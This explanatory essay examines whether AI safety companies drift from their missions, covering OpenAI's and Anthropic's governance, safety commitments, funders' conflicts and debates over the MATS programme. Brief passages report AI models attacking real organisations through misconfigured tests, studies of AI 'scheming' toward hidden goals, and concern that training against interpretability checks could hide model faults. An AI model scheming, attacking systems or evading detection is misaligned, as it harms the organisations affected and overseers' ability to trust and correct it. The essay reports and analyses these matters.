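Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general artificial intelligence and use it to solve other problems. Legg nonetheless considered AI the greatest risk of the century. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got it to accept an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. They then spent years negotiating for more independence, which Google refused in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to speed up its work, and in 2025 it dropped a public promise not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis and a colleague explained the 2025 change by saying that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Hassabis has also said that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer if the choice had been his,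 but he gave up much of that choice when he sold the company.

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid this by having no owners. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), by the legal scholar Gad Weiss, describes how that changed. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges and a mission to benefit "humanity as a whole". In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control so that it could sell shares to pay for computing power and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. According to press reports, Microsoft's cap was 20 times its first $1 billion.

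In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the nonprofit's control over the company with a shareholding. A $6.6 billion funding round reportedly depended on removing the caps on investors' profits within two years. After public protests the nonprofit kept control, but in October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its investors now hold ordinary shares. OpenAI has not said publicly what happened to each cap, though Transformer reported that the caps were gone.

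OpenAI said in 2019, and again in 2024, that it needed to change its corporate structure because its mission required more money than donors would give. This is believable, since OpenAI says it received only about $130 million of the original pledges. But a shortage of money doesn't explain everything. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Less than a year later, both team leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other teams.

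Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its direction. They reasoned that somebody has to study the most capable models to make them safe, and that a careful company at the frontier could influence the others. Anthropic says it had a version of its Claude model in spring 2022 but held it back to avoid speeding up the AI race. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had started the race anyway. By October 2026 it expected to be worth $1.5 trillion on the stock market, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

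Reaching the frontier was always part of Anthropic's plan, so it is weak evidence of drift. The change to its safety policy is stronger evidence. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it had dropped the promise in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that stopping while others raced ahead would help nobody.

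Kaplan may be right, but Anthropic could have used the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. A promise to pause matters only when a company has something to lose by pausing, and it has the most to lose when competitors are close. Every other frontier developer can also use Kaplan's argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop first.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The following month it published its S-1, the document American companies must file before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry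 does. Evaluators inside the company could tell outsiders about a danger sooner, but their presence does not commit Anthropic to stopping.

Anthropic has sometimes accepted losses for its principles. In February 2026 it refused to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military suppliers. So a company can give up some of its commitments and still keep others at real cost to its business.

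### Mechanize, Conjecture and Goodfire

Critics often add Mechanize to the list. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded it in 2025 after working at Epoch, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and has received much of its money from donors worried about AI risk. Mechanize sells simulated training tasks to developers and aims to automate all work. Its founders argue that full automation would make people far richer and will happen whether or not any one company pursues it.

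Mechanize never claimed to be a safety company, so it has not drifted. It fits Habryka's warning about where people from the AI safety community will look for profit. But its founders learned about AI progress at a research group, which weakens the case for keeping people in such groups to protect against this.

Conjecture and Goodfire receive less attention, but both published their aims early and later explained how their plans had changed. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022 as a for-profit alignment research company. They raised money from technology investors but said they had kept voting control. They also published a policy of withholding findings that might speed up AI development.

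Conjecture began with several projects, including interpretability. Within about a year it had moved most of its effort to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow. It presented this as a safer alternative to models nobody understands. It also sold a transcription tool that had little to do with safety, but it had said from the start that products would pay for research. Anonymous critics on the Effective Altruism Forum complained in 2023 that its research was weak and that it had tried to grow too quickly. Conjecture did not join the race to build more powerful AI, and Leahy became one of the best-known campaigners for stopping it. Its record is better evidence that a safety company can have little effect than that it will become dangerous.

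Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024 as a public benefit corporation, to help people understand and control the inner workings of AI models. It still does this, but now also uses its findings to change how models train. Some safety researchers object that training a model to pass an interpretability tool's checks may make the model's faults undetectable to that tool. Goodfire answers that developers need a better way to control what a model learns than rewarding or penalising its answers. The disagreement is about both whether the original purpose is wise and whether Goodfire has kept to it, and the company is too young for anyone to know.

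### Famous companies are not a sample

AI companies mostly become famous by building powerful models. A safety company that stays small and does what it promised will rarely make the news. Suppose people start 100 safety companies, and five go on to build frontier models and become famous. Someone who judged by the famous ones would conclude that safety companies always end up building frontier models, although 95 had not.

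Defenders can make the opposite mistake by counting every small start-up that has stayed out of the race as having kept its purpose. A company with ten employees and no data centre may have had no chance to join the race, and a company that went bankrupt in its second year did not keep its purpose in any useful sense.

The critics' argument could also hold even if few companies drift. In the imaginary group, if each of the 95 small companies did one unit of good and each of the five large ones did 20 units of harm, the group would do slightly more harm than good. A low rate of drift is reassuring only if the companies that drift are not much more powerful than the rest.

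Even if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were a random sample, and all three had drifted, they would be little evidence of how often safety companies drift. If 37% of safety companies drifted, three chosen at random would all have drifted about one time in 20. The sample would be good evidence against a rate much lower than 37%, but would not be enough to tell a rate of 40% from one of 90%. Weiss similarly declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic, because with only two companies nobody can separate the effects of their legal structures from the effects of everything else unusual about them.

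A fair test would start with a list of companies made before their outcomes were known, such as every company that entered a safety incubator or applied to a particular funder in certain years. Researchers would record each company's stated purpose at that date and decide in advance what counted as drift, such as a fall in the share of staff doing safety work, the sale of products that make models more capable, or the removal of a published commitment. They would keep failed companies on the list and follow nonprofits founded in the same years for comparison, since nonprofits can drift too. They would need about 80 organisations in each group to distinguish a drift rate of 20% from one of 40%, and there may not yet be 80 safety companies old enough to study.

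Nobody seems to have published a dataset on whether AI safety companies keep their purpose. Weiss cites a study by Michael Dorff and colleagues, who found 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture capital investments overall. This shows that investors sometimes back companies with a public purpose, but not whether those companies kept to it.

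Microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people, has better data. Its most notorious case is Compartamos, a Mexican charity that became a company. In 2007 its owners sold shares worth about $450 million while its borrowers were paying more than 80% interest a year. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm looked for the same kind of change in several hundred lenders from more than 70 countries in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010). They used average loan size as a sign of drift, because poorer people usually borrow less, and found that it had not risen across the industry.

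Compartamos was therefore not typical of microfinance lenders. But Mersland and Strøm found that higher profits were associated with larger loans, so the pressure that critics of commercial lenders described was real. The comparison with AI is loose, because a microlender doesn't have to match its largest rival's spending to stay in business.

### How companies come under pressure

Founders who worry about investors often try to keep them from gaining a majority of votes. Weiss argues that this overlooks investors' informal power. Venture capitalists usually provide money in stages, so a company that is running out of cash has to satisfy them before each new round. If the existing investors refuse to invest more, others take it as a bad sign. A technology company that supplies both money and computing power has even more influence.

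Pressure from an investor can work even on directors who care only about the public. Weiss imagines a safety feature that would add 10 units of social benefit to a product but make it less profitable. If the product would do 50 units of good without the feature, and the investor will pay only for that version, the directors give in because the alternative is no product at all. But if the product would do 5 units of harm without the feature, they would rather release nothing, so they can refuse. Well-intentioned directors can therefore stop a product that is harmful on balance, but they may still have to give up safety improvements to one that isn't.

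Employees can apply pressure too. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire him, investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign. Many of them stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

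Weiss notes that people often cite this episode as evidence that formal control means little. It is a less clear test of whether a board can put safety first, because the directors said only that Altman had not been candid with them, and a law firm that OpenAI later hired blamed a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. Employees might have behaved differently if the board had described a specific danger.

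Customers affect a company mainly through its budget. Marius Hobbhahn worried that staff at Apollo Research would gradually move to whatever work sold. At a frontier developer, spending also comes years before sales. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times the $131 billion it has in hand. A company with such commitments needs its sales to keep growing, so a long pause could threaten its survival even if every shareholder supported the pause.

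Competition adds to all these pressures. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the founders believe this themselves, they would choose that plan without pressure from investors.

### What public benefit status and profit caps can do

The simplest safeguard is to register as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic also warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission.

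This gives directors permission to put safety first, but Weiss thinks they mostly had it already. An ordinary company's directors can usually defend a safety measure as good for long-term profits, and courts rarely overrule them. The public also can't sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. In Delaware only shareholders can, and they need 2% of the shares, which would cost $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. The threshold drops to $2 million worth of shares when a company lists on a stock exchange. According to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Anthropic has now listed, which makes such a lawsuit much easier to bring.

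A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, according to state records that CNBC found the following year.

OpenAI capped investors' profits to weaken the temptation to put money first. Weiss doubts that the caps could do this, because a technology company may invest to get early access to a product or to sell computing power, and the caps don't limit those gains. A cap can also make an ordinary investor less patient, because someone who has nearly reached the limit gains little from a safety measure that would make the company more valuable in ten years.

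### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's safeguard against investors is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Unlike most trusts, it exists to serve the company's purpose rather than to benefit particular people. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic chose the first group. The filing divides power between the trust and other shareholders as follows.

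| Share class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors and others | The remaining 49.9% of those votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
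| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the F share. If a simple majority decides, four people can outvote every public investor. Once most founders have left and the F share is gone, shareholders will elect only about a third of the directors each year, which will slow a hostile takeover.

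These rules protect Anthropic well against impatient shareholders, but they do less to protect its mission from the company's founders. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The Standard reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

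The trust has never publicly blocked a decision by Anthropic's management. Company policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the safety rules, but the company still dropped its promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or they may have improved other decisions in private.

Another problem with outside guardians, Weiss argues, is that they know less about the technology than the people they supervise. He also thinks most start-ups could not adopt such unusual structures without losing investors to more conventional companies. Few founders can be as selective about investors as Anthropic's were. The company's first large funding round raised $124 million, when the median for that stage was $11 million, and the lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, was already worried about AI risk.

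Even sympathetic investors may not keep their shares. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX led Anthropic's next funding round. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the shares to the highest bidders, including an Abu Dhabi investment company.

### The safeguard that worked

Nonprofit control of OpenAI is the one safeguard that has clearly changed a major decision by a frontier developer, and it worked because state officials could enforce it. American charities hold their assets for a public purpose, and state attorneys general can sue if a charity gives those assets away. In April 2025 a group that included three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop OpenAI's restructuring. The following month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after talks with both offices.

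The nonprofit's own board had supported the original plan, so the people responsible for the safeguard had been ready to give it up. Delaware also set conditions for not objecting. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, and a committee of the nonprofit must be able to stop a model's release.

The officials did not win everything. Investors received ordinary shares, and the boards of the nonprofit and the company now have nearly the same members. The nonprofit also owns about a quarter of the company, so how much it can give away depends on OpenAI's success. Still, the attorneys general could press for these terms only because OpenAI had started as a charity. They would have had no similar power over a safety start-up founded as an ordinary company.

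### Funders who give up their shares

Donors who invest in safety companies can also develop a conflict of interest. A foundation that pays for research on AI regulation will have a reason to prefer weak rules if it owns shares in the companies those rules would affect.

On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, announced that by default it will keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. Neither will Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says that the charity will receive the shares immediately instead. Coefficient invests because some of the most important safety work happens in companies, and it wants some of the value it helps create to return to charity. Manifund's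 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though grants will remain its main method.

The couple had dealt with an earlier conflict in a similar way. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. The money can go only to philanthropy, but the stake still gains value if Anthropic does. The new policy goes further because the benefit goes to a malaria charity rather than to Coefficient's AI programmes.

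The policy protects Coefficient's independence better than it protects the companies' purpose. The Against Malaria Foundation has a financial interest in its shares rising in value and no expertise in AI safety. Coefficient will also have no shareholder's vote to use against a company that drifts from its purpose, though it could negotiate other rights when it invests. Weiss notes that an ordinary company's charter or shareholder agreement can give a particular party a veto over certain decisions. Coefficient could, for example, ask for a veto over changes to a published safety commitment and keep it after giving away the shares.

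Giving up shares in individual companies also doesn't change a funder's other wealth, and Chen suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their fortunes tied to AI. The Astralis Foundation, a smaller European funder, is stricter about its own funding and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. That rule would be harder for the whole field to adopt, because much of the new money that Manifund expects will come from those employees.

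## How the argument divides the AI safety community

Much of the dispute over founders comes from older disagreements within the AI safety community. Its members differ over how fast the field should grow, whom it should admire, whose money it should take, and whether people need to fear a catastrophe to help prevent one. The same person can side with the founders on one question and the researchers on another. For example, someone who wants the field to grow quickly can still oppose taking money from OpenAI.

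### Growth or quality

Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. A field-builder who broadly agreed with him made the best case for accepting the side effects of this growth. The field-builder argued that investment banks, consultancies and trading firms also face crowds of applicants who have studied the selection criteria, and these firms still seem to hire well. On this view, AI safety may have to grow anyway and accept some newcomers who mainly want money or prestige. The field-builder admitted that AI safety often gets poor feedback, which makes bad choices harder to spot.

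Critics worry that a larger pool of applicants would lower average quality and take more of skilled people's time to sort, and that a harsher filter would reject more good candidates by mistake. Promising beginners also learn from the people around them, so a local group full of weak recruits may hold them back before they reach a programme like MATS. One critic suspects that a few researchers produce most of the field's value, and that talented colleagues attract such people more than the field's size does.

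Habryka, who wrote the most detailed criticism of *AI safety undervalues founders*, doubts that growth has achieved much so far. He claimed that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, is about as well aligned as anything Anthropic is making, and that progress on safety would be much the same if applied safety researchers had never worked at companies like Anthropic. Another commenter asked him for evidence of the comparison and got no answer in the thread. The comparison could also support the opposite conclusion. Western developers publish many of their safety methods, so if Kimi K2 behaves well, its makers may have benefited from that research.

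The dispute is most concrete at MATS, which accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Of the summer 2025 applicants who completed every stage, it accepted about 7%. Its acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for the winter 2026 programme. Kidd says that participants' ratings from mentors, job placements and scores on a standard coding test have all risen consistently.

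Habryka replied that the typical participant had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. He said that by the end of the programme, half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagrees, based on his own experience, but he would bet that the average participant now spends far more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years ago. He considers that an improvement. MATS has repeatedly offered workshops and reading groups on strategy, but these drew much less interest than its seminars.

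Both men could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MATS once had 100 applicants, 80 of whom understood the arguments about catastrophe well. It admitted 33 people purely on technical skill, which was unrelated to understanding the arguments, so about 26 of those admitted understood them. Three years later, 800 of its 2,000 applicants understand the arguments. It admits 86 people (4.3%), again on technical skill alone, and about 34 of them understand the arguments.

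The share of participants who understand has fallen from 80% to 40%, as Habryka complains, but their number has risen from 26 to 34. Kidd similarly thinks that participants who are good at connecting theory with experiments form a smaller share of each cohort than before, but that their number has generally grown. He also reports that technical skill has risen because participants now come from the top 4% of applicants instead of the top third.

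How much less selective MATS would become by requiring both qualities depends on how many applicants understand the arguments. In the example, MATS could have filled all 86 places from the 800 applicants who understood them and still taken only the best 11% of that group. If only 200 had understood, it would have needed to take 43% of them, making it less selective than in 2022. Nobody in the exchange gave the real number, so it is unclear whether MATS faces a serious trade-off.

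People on each side present their evidence with more confidence than it supports. Kidd had no charts ready when he described the technical improvement. Habryka pointed out that the ratings could rise because MATS had recruited more mentors who mainly want skill in machine learning, and Kidd agreed that this was basically what had happened. The acceptance rate fell mostly because more people applied. Transformer reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, so the programme could admit more people and still reject a larger share of applicants.

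Habryka offered only his impressions. The most useful account comes from a participant who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts and thought quality had slipped slightly. In this participant's view, the earlier cohort had more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. Some members of the later cohort seemed never to have thought about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, although most were very concerned. If a few exceptional people do most of the important work, losing them could matter more than raising the average.

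The same participant suggested a simple test, taken without internet access, of basic questions such as why training might give an AI system a drive to seek power. If MATS gave every cohort this test at the start and the end, it could check Habryka's claim within a year. Applicants would prepare for it, as they do for the coding test, but they would at least have to read the arguments. Kidd has said he would like an independent body to evaluate AI safety programmes, as GiveWell evaluates global charities, and would fund one if he did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

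How much a lack of understanding matters depends on what participants do next. Someone who runs experiments for an experienced mentor can leave the choice of problem to the mentor, and Kidd says most mentors want this kind of help. Habryka answered that even good researchers don't necessarily know what matters most for the field, and that large organisations will always press a training programme to supply people who carry out plans instead of making them. On this point, Kidd's essay supports Habryka's criticism of MATS, because founders have to make plans. Kidd can reply that about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, though he did not say what counted as founding something or how well their organisations had done.

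### Who gets the respect?

In Kidd's first month in AI safety, somebody told him that newcomers have to work out "what tier of god-tier" they are. He took this to mean that his physics doctorate and three years leading a successful student group did not qualify him to do research. He complains that the field judges people's status by standards designed for researchers. He says the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives most of its attention to researchers and academics, and that the founders on its podcast almost always do research-heavy jobs.

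The field-builder who defended growth thought the community also applies a double standard. It is happy for researchers to choose a topic because it interests them or impresses others, but it expects people who build organisations to be committed enough to accept less respect and an uncertain income. The field-builder knew quite a few competent builders who had left as a result.

Nanda disagreed in his reply to Kidd's essay, saying that founding an organisation already carries a lot of prestige, at least once it seems to have some momentum. A founder of Redwood Research, which studies AI control, questioned whether founders and researchers are separate groups, since anyone running a research organisation has to understand the research. But the same founder agreed that the community undervalues people who make others more productive, and said this makes it harder for MATS to hire.

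Nanda's condition about momentum partly reconciles the two views. A founder with funding and ten employees may be widely admired, while someone who leaves a research job to write a business plan isn't. Kidd is mainly concerned with the second person, who has to decide whether to start. If founders get little respect early on and a lot later, the field could still have too few of them.

Someone could test this by counting the guests on the podcasts Kidd mentions, comparing the pay of founders and researchers with similar experience, or following people who were offered a research job and funding for a new organisation at the same time. A survey of people who had left the field would be even better, since any count of its members misses those discouraged by low status. No one arguing about status cites any such study.

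The available figures are inconclusive. A tenth of MATS alumni have become founders, a large share for a research programme, and Kidd says he did little to encourage them beyond a short talk in each round. Incubators have also had many more applicants than places, so plenty of people want to found something. But these applicants may be exactly the people who don't care about status, and neither figure shows how many others gave up on the idea.

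A better test began in September 2026. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving did what Kidd had asked of funders by launching Project Tailwind, a call for founders that lists projects it wants and offers from $200,000 for an idea to more than $200 million for a mature organisation. If many good founders now appear, a lack of money and encouragement was probably holding them back. If they don't, temperament or a shortage of people with good enough judgement is a more likely explanation. But Tailwind changes pay and prestige together, so even a great success would not show that status was the main problem.

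### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing quickly. Manifund lists the main funders and how much they give. Its figures are partly guesswork, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Connection with AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Main donors placed an Anthropic stake in a nonprofit vehicle |
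| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advises wealthy donors and recommends grants |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Also invests for profit in its own areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Takes no money from major AI companies or their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic |
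| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are among its donors |

With the smaller funders on Manifund's list included, the total rises from about $570 million for 2025 to $1.85 billion for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes directly from a frontier developer, accounts for roughly an eighth of the 2026 total. Companies are also contributing computing power. In October 2026 Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

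People can distrust this money without believing that donors will order researchers to hide bad results. A donor whose fortune depends on OpenAI's shares may sincerely think that better safety tools are more useful than a law that would slow the company down. Researchers who hope for a grant can guess that preference without being told. After ten years, the field might have excellent work on making models behave well and hardly any on whether companies should build them.

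There are signs of this kind of influence, but they are hard to interpret. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which he called misguided, partly to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Supporters of that research would say it became popular because it was promising. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience focuses on biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of models and effects on young people. It does not list restraining developers as a focus, though work on model safety could conceivably include it. By November 2026 the foundation had not published the list of grants it had been finalising in June, so outsiders could not check whether any supported such work.

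Tallinn is a strong counterexample to the claim that people with a financial stake in AI will oppose restrictions on it. His stated funding priorities include speed limits on AI, off-switches, liability laws and committees that can veto projects, all of which could make his Anthropic shares less valuable. But he was worried about AI before he invested. An employee who joined a frontier developer because of its mission and then became rich there may be less willing to fund efforts to restrict that company.

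The best reply to the worry about independence is that the field was never independent. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the listed money in 2025, and its share should fall to about 54% in 2026. Researchers whom Coefficient turned down had few other funders to ask. New donors will have different opinions about which research looks promising, even if many own shares in the same companies. Their opinions will differ less on how strictly governments should regulate those companies, because they share a financial interest in the outcome.

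The Survival and Flourishing Fund shows how much a single funding process can harm the organisations that depend on it. Habryka told Chen that the fund abruptly stopped making fast grants to advocacy groups in 2026. He said that about 25 organisations had expected money under the usual rules, and that the delay affected between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka was planning a rival system at the time, so he had a reason to describe the problem harshly. But Manifund reports that the fund's organisers later admitted to confusion and delays, and to not passing on some grants their evaluators had recommended.

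Habryka's alternative, Lightcone Commons, tries to let rich people give without having to trust a single adviser. It adapts a method that he had helped develop for the older fund, and he explained to Chen how it works:

1. Organisations apply for money.
2. Each evaluator lists the order in which he or she would fund them, and how much each should get.
3. Each donor chooses which evaluators to rely on.
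4. A computer shows the donor which grants an extra million dollars would produce.
5. The donor then decides how much to give, which can be nothing.

The final step makes the system attractive to cautious donors, who can see where their money would go before giving it. It also gives donors back some of the control that independent evaluators were supposed to remove. A donor with shares in Anthropic could notice that the next million would go to a group campaigning for strict limits on Anthropic, then choose a different evaluator or stop giving. Donors could rule this out by committing a fixed sum before seeing the list, though fewer might then take part.

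Chen, who runs an incubator, says that when money is plentiful, the field runs short of organisations, people and good ideas. Undergraduates approach him wanting to help distribute the new fortunes, and he tells them to start something worth funding instead. That shortage is a better argument for Kidd's request for more founders than the older one, that companies can reach investors' money. It also weakens the case for making the new organisations companies, since a nonprofit with a good plan may no longer have much trouble paying its staff.

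### Must a builder believe in the danger?

Dan Lahav runs Irregular, the company whose misconfigured tests let AI models attack real organisations. According to Bloomberg, he told a conference in November 2026 that he thought the risk of humanity dying out this decade was "very close to zero". Many people in AI safety would find that estimate alarming from someone whose job is to test the most advanced models.

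The remark is limited evidence of Lahav's views on extinction, because the end of the decade was only about four years away, and people can think extinction very unlikely by 2030 but still fear it by 2100. He has also argued that testers may need to give some models controlled access to the real internet to measure their hacking abilities properly, which suggests he doesn't think the models are harmless. Even if he does consider the risk of the worst outcomes negligible, he could still supply useful safety tests, since a bank or a hospital needs to know whether a model can break into its systems.

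Believing that AI is dangerous matters least in work that someone else can check. An engineer who thinks the idea is silly can design a tamper-proof casing, and the buyer can test it. The belief matters more when nobody can check the work, such as when deciding whether to spend another month looking for a rare kind of sabotage that no customer has asked about. Habryka says he would be very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk. A MATS mentor in the same discussion cared more about whether technical researchers wanted to understand how intelligence works, and thought concern about catastrophe was only sometimes a good sign of that.

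Believing in the risk also does not guarantee careful work. Anthropic's founders take catastrophic risk very seriously, but their company did not check the internet connections in Irregular's tests either. The history of the frontier developers is a larger example. In Transformer, METR researcher Daniel Filan compared it to discovering that people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

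People's beliefs about the risk have much more influence on which problems they put first. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% would expect a project that cuts it by a tenth to reduce it by one percentage point. For someone who puts it at 0.01%, the reduction is a thousand times smaller, and almost any project that stops ordinary cybercrime will look like a better use of the money. The two could agree on how well both projects work and still disagree on the budget. This is a good reason to buy tools from sceptical founders but not let them decide alone what the tools are for.

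The same reasoning does not justify leaving the agenda entirely to people already convinced of the danger. In 2025 a group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. According to Transformer, they warned that people who already expect AI to go rogue may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, particularly when a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers. They took the risk of scheming seriously, and wanted experts to make more careful claims. A sceptic who reads the same transcripts and asks for a better control experiment helps the field.

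### A narrow group on both sides

Founders and researchers also have a lot in common. Most of them live in or near San Francisco or London, know one another, and apply to the same funders. Transformer's other essay, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, argues that neither group should decide for everyone else how much risk from AI is acceptable. It describes a protest against the AI race, held in San Francisco in March 2026, that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

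The people missing from the field may have different priorities. A 2025 survey by Seismic, which studies public attitudes to AI, found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but few women work in AI safety, especially in technical jobs. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, grew up in India and asks how a solution can benefit people like him if they have no voice in it. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will write laws for whichever organised groups turn up, so a movement that avoids ordinary politics will have little influence on those laws.

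Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement could backfire. In the same Seismic survey, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. A broad coalition might therefore win rules on data centres and child safety while dropping existential risk, the danger that AI safety was founded to address. Leicht also fears that a badly run campaign would waste the field's two best assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

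Both arguments are persuasive because they concern different decisions. Voters can't judge whether a secure chip works or which of two designs is better. But experience in chip design or machine learning gives nobody a special right to decide how much danger a country should accept in return for faster medical research, or who should pay when a model causes harm, because these aren't technical questions. Giving founders more influence over such decisions at researchers' expense would replace one small group with another. The survey result does mean that democratic control has a drawback for people who fear extinction, since the public may choose to put its effort into other problems.

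### When AI does the experiments

These disputes all assume that people do the research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated ten specific failures they had been assigned. The company was reporting on its own system, but if such results hold up, a field that has struggled to find enough people to run experiments could soon run many more with its existing staff.

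Open-ended research looks harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may judge answers that differ from their own harshly. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results, so the failure is less likely to be specific to one model.

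The two findings are consistent. Anthropic's system had a known fault to reduce, so it could measure its progress, while the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. If this difference lasts, running experiments will require little human work before choosing them does. Kidd expects something similar. In the discussion of his essay, he wrote that mentors may start to value knowledge of strategy again as AI takes over the work of people who mainly run experiments. He added that people who can manage growing organisations already seem to be in greater demand.

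That would support Habryka's side of the argument about MATS, because the programme would be selecting for coding and experimental skills that AI can increasingly supply. It would also support Kidd's argument about founders, but only for founders who understand the problem. With AI agents writing the code, a founder could test an idea with two colleagues instead of twenty, but a founder with poor judgement could produce a lot of useless work just as quickly.

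AI would speed up the work of hard-technology founders less than that of researchers. An AI system can help design a chip or check its circuits, but a factory still has to make the chip, and engineers still have to install it in data centres whose owners may not want it. Founders who can get this done could become relatively scarcer as software gets easier to write. Automated research also needs computing power and access to the strongest models, which frontier developers control. A nonprofit that relied on those developers for the AI systems that do its research, as well as for its donors' fortunes, would find it even harder to criticise them.
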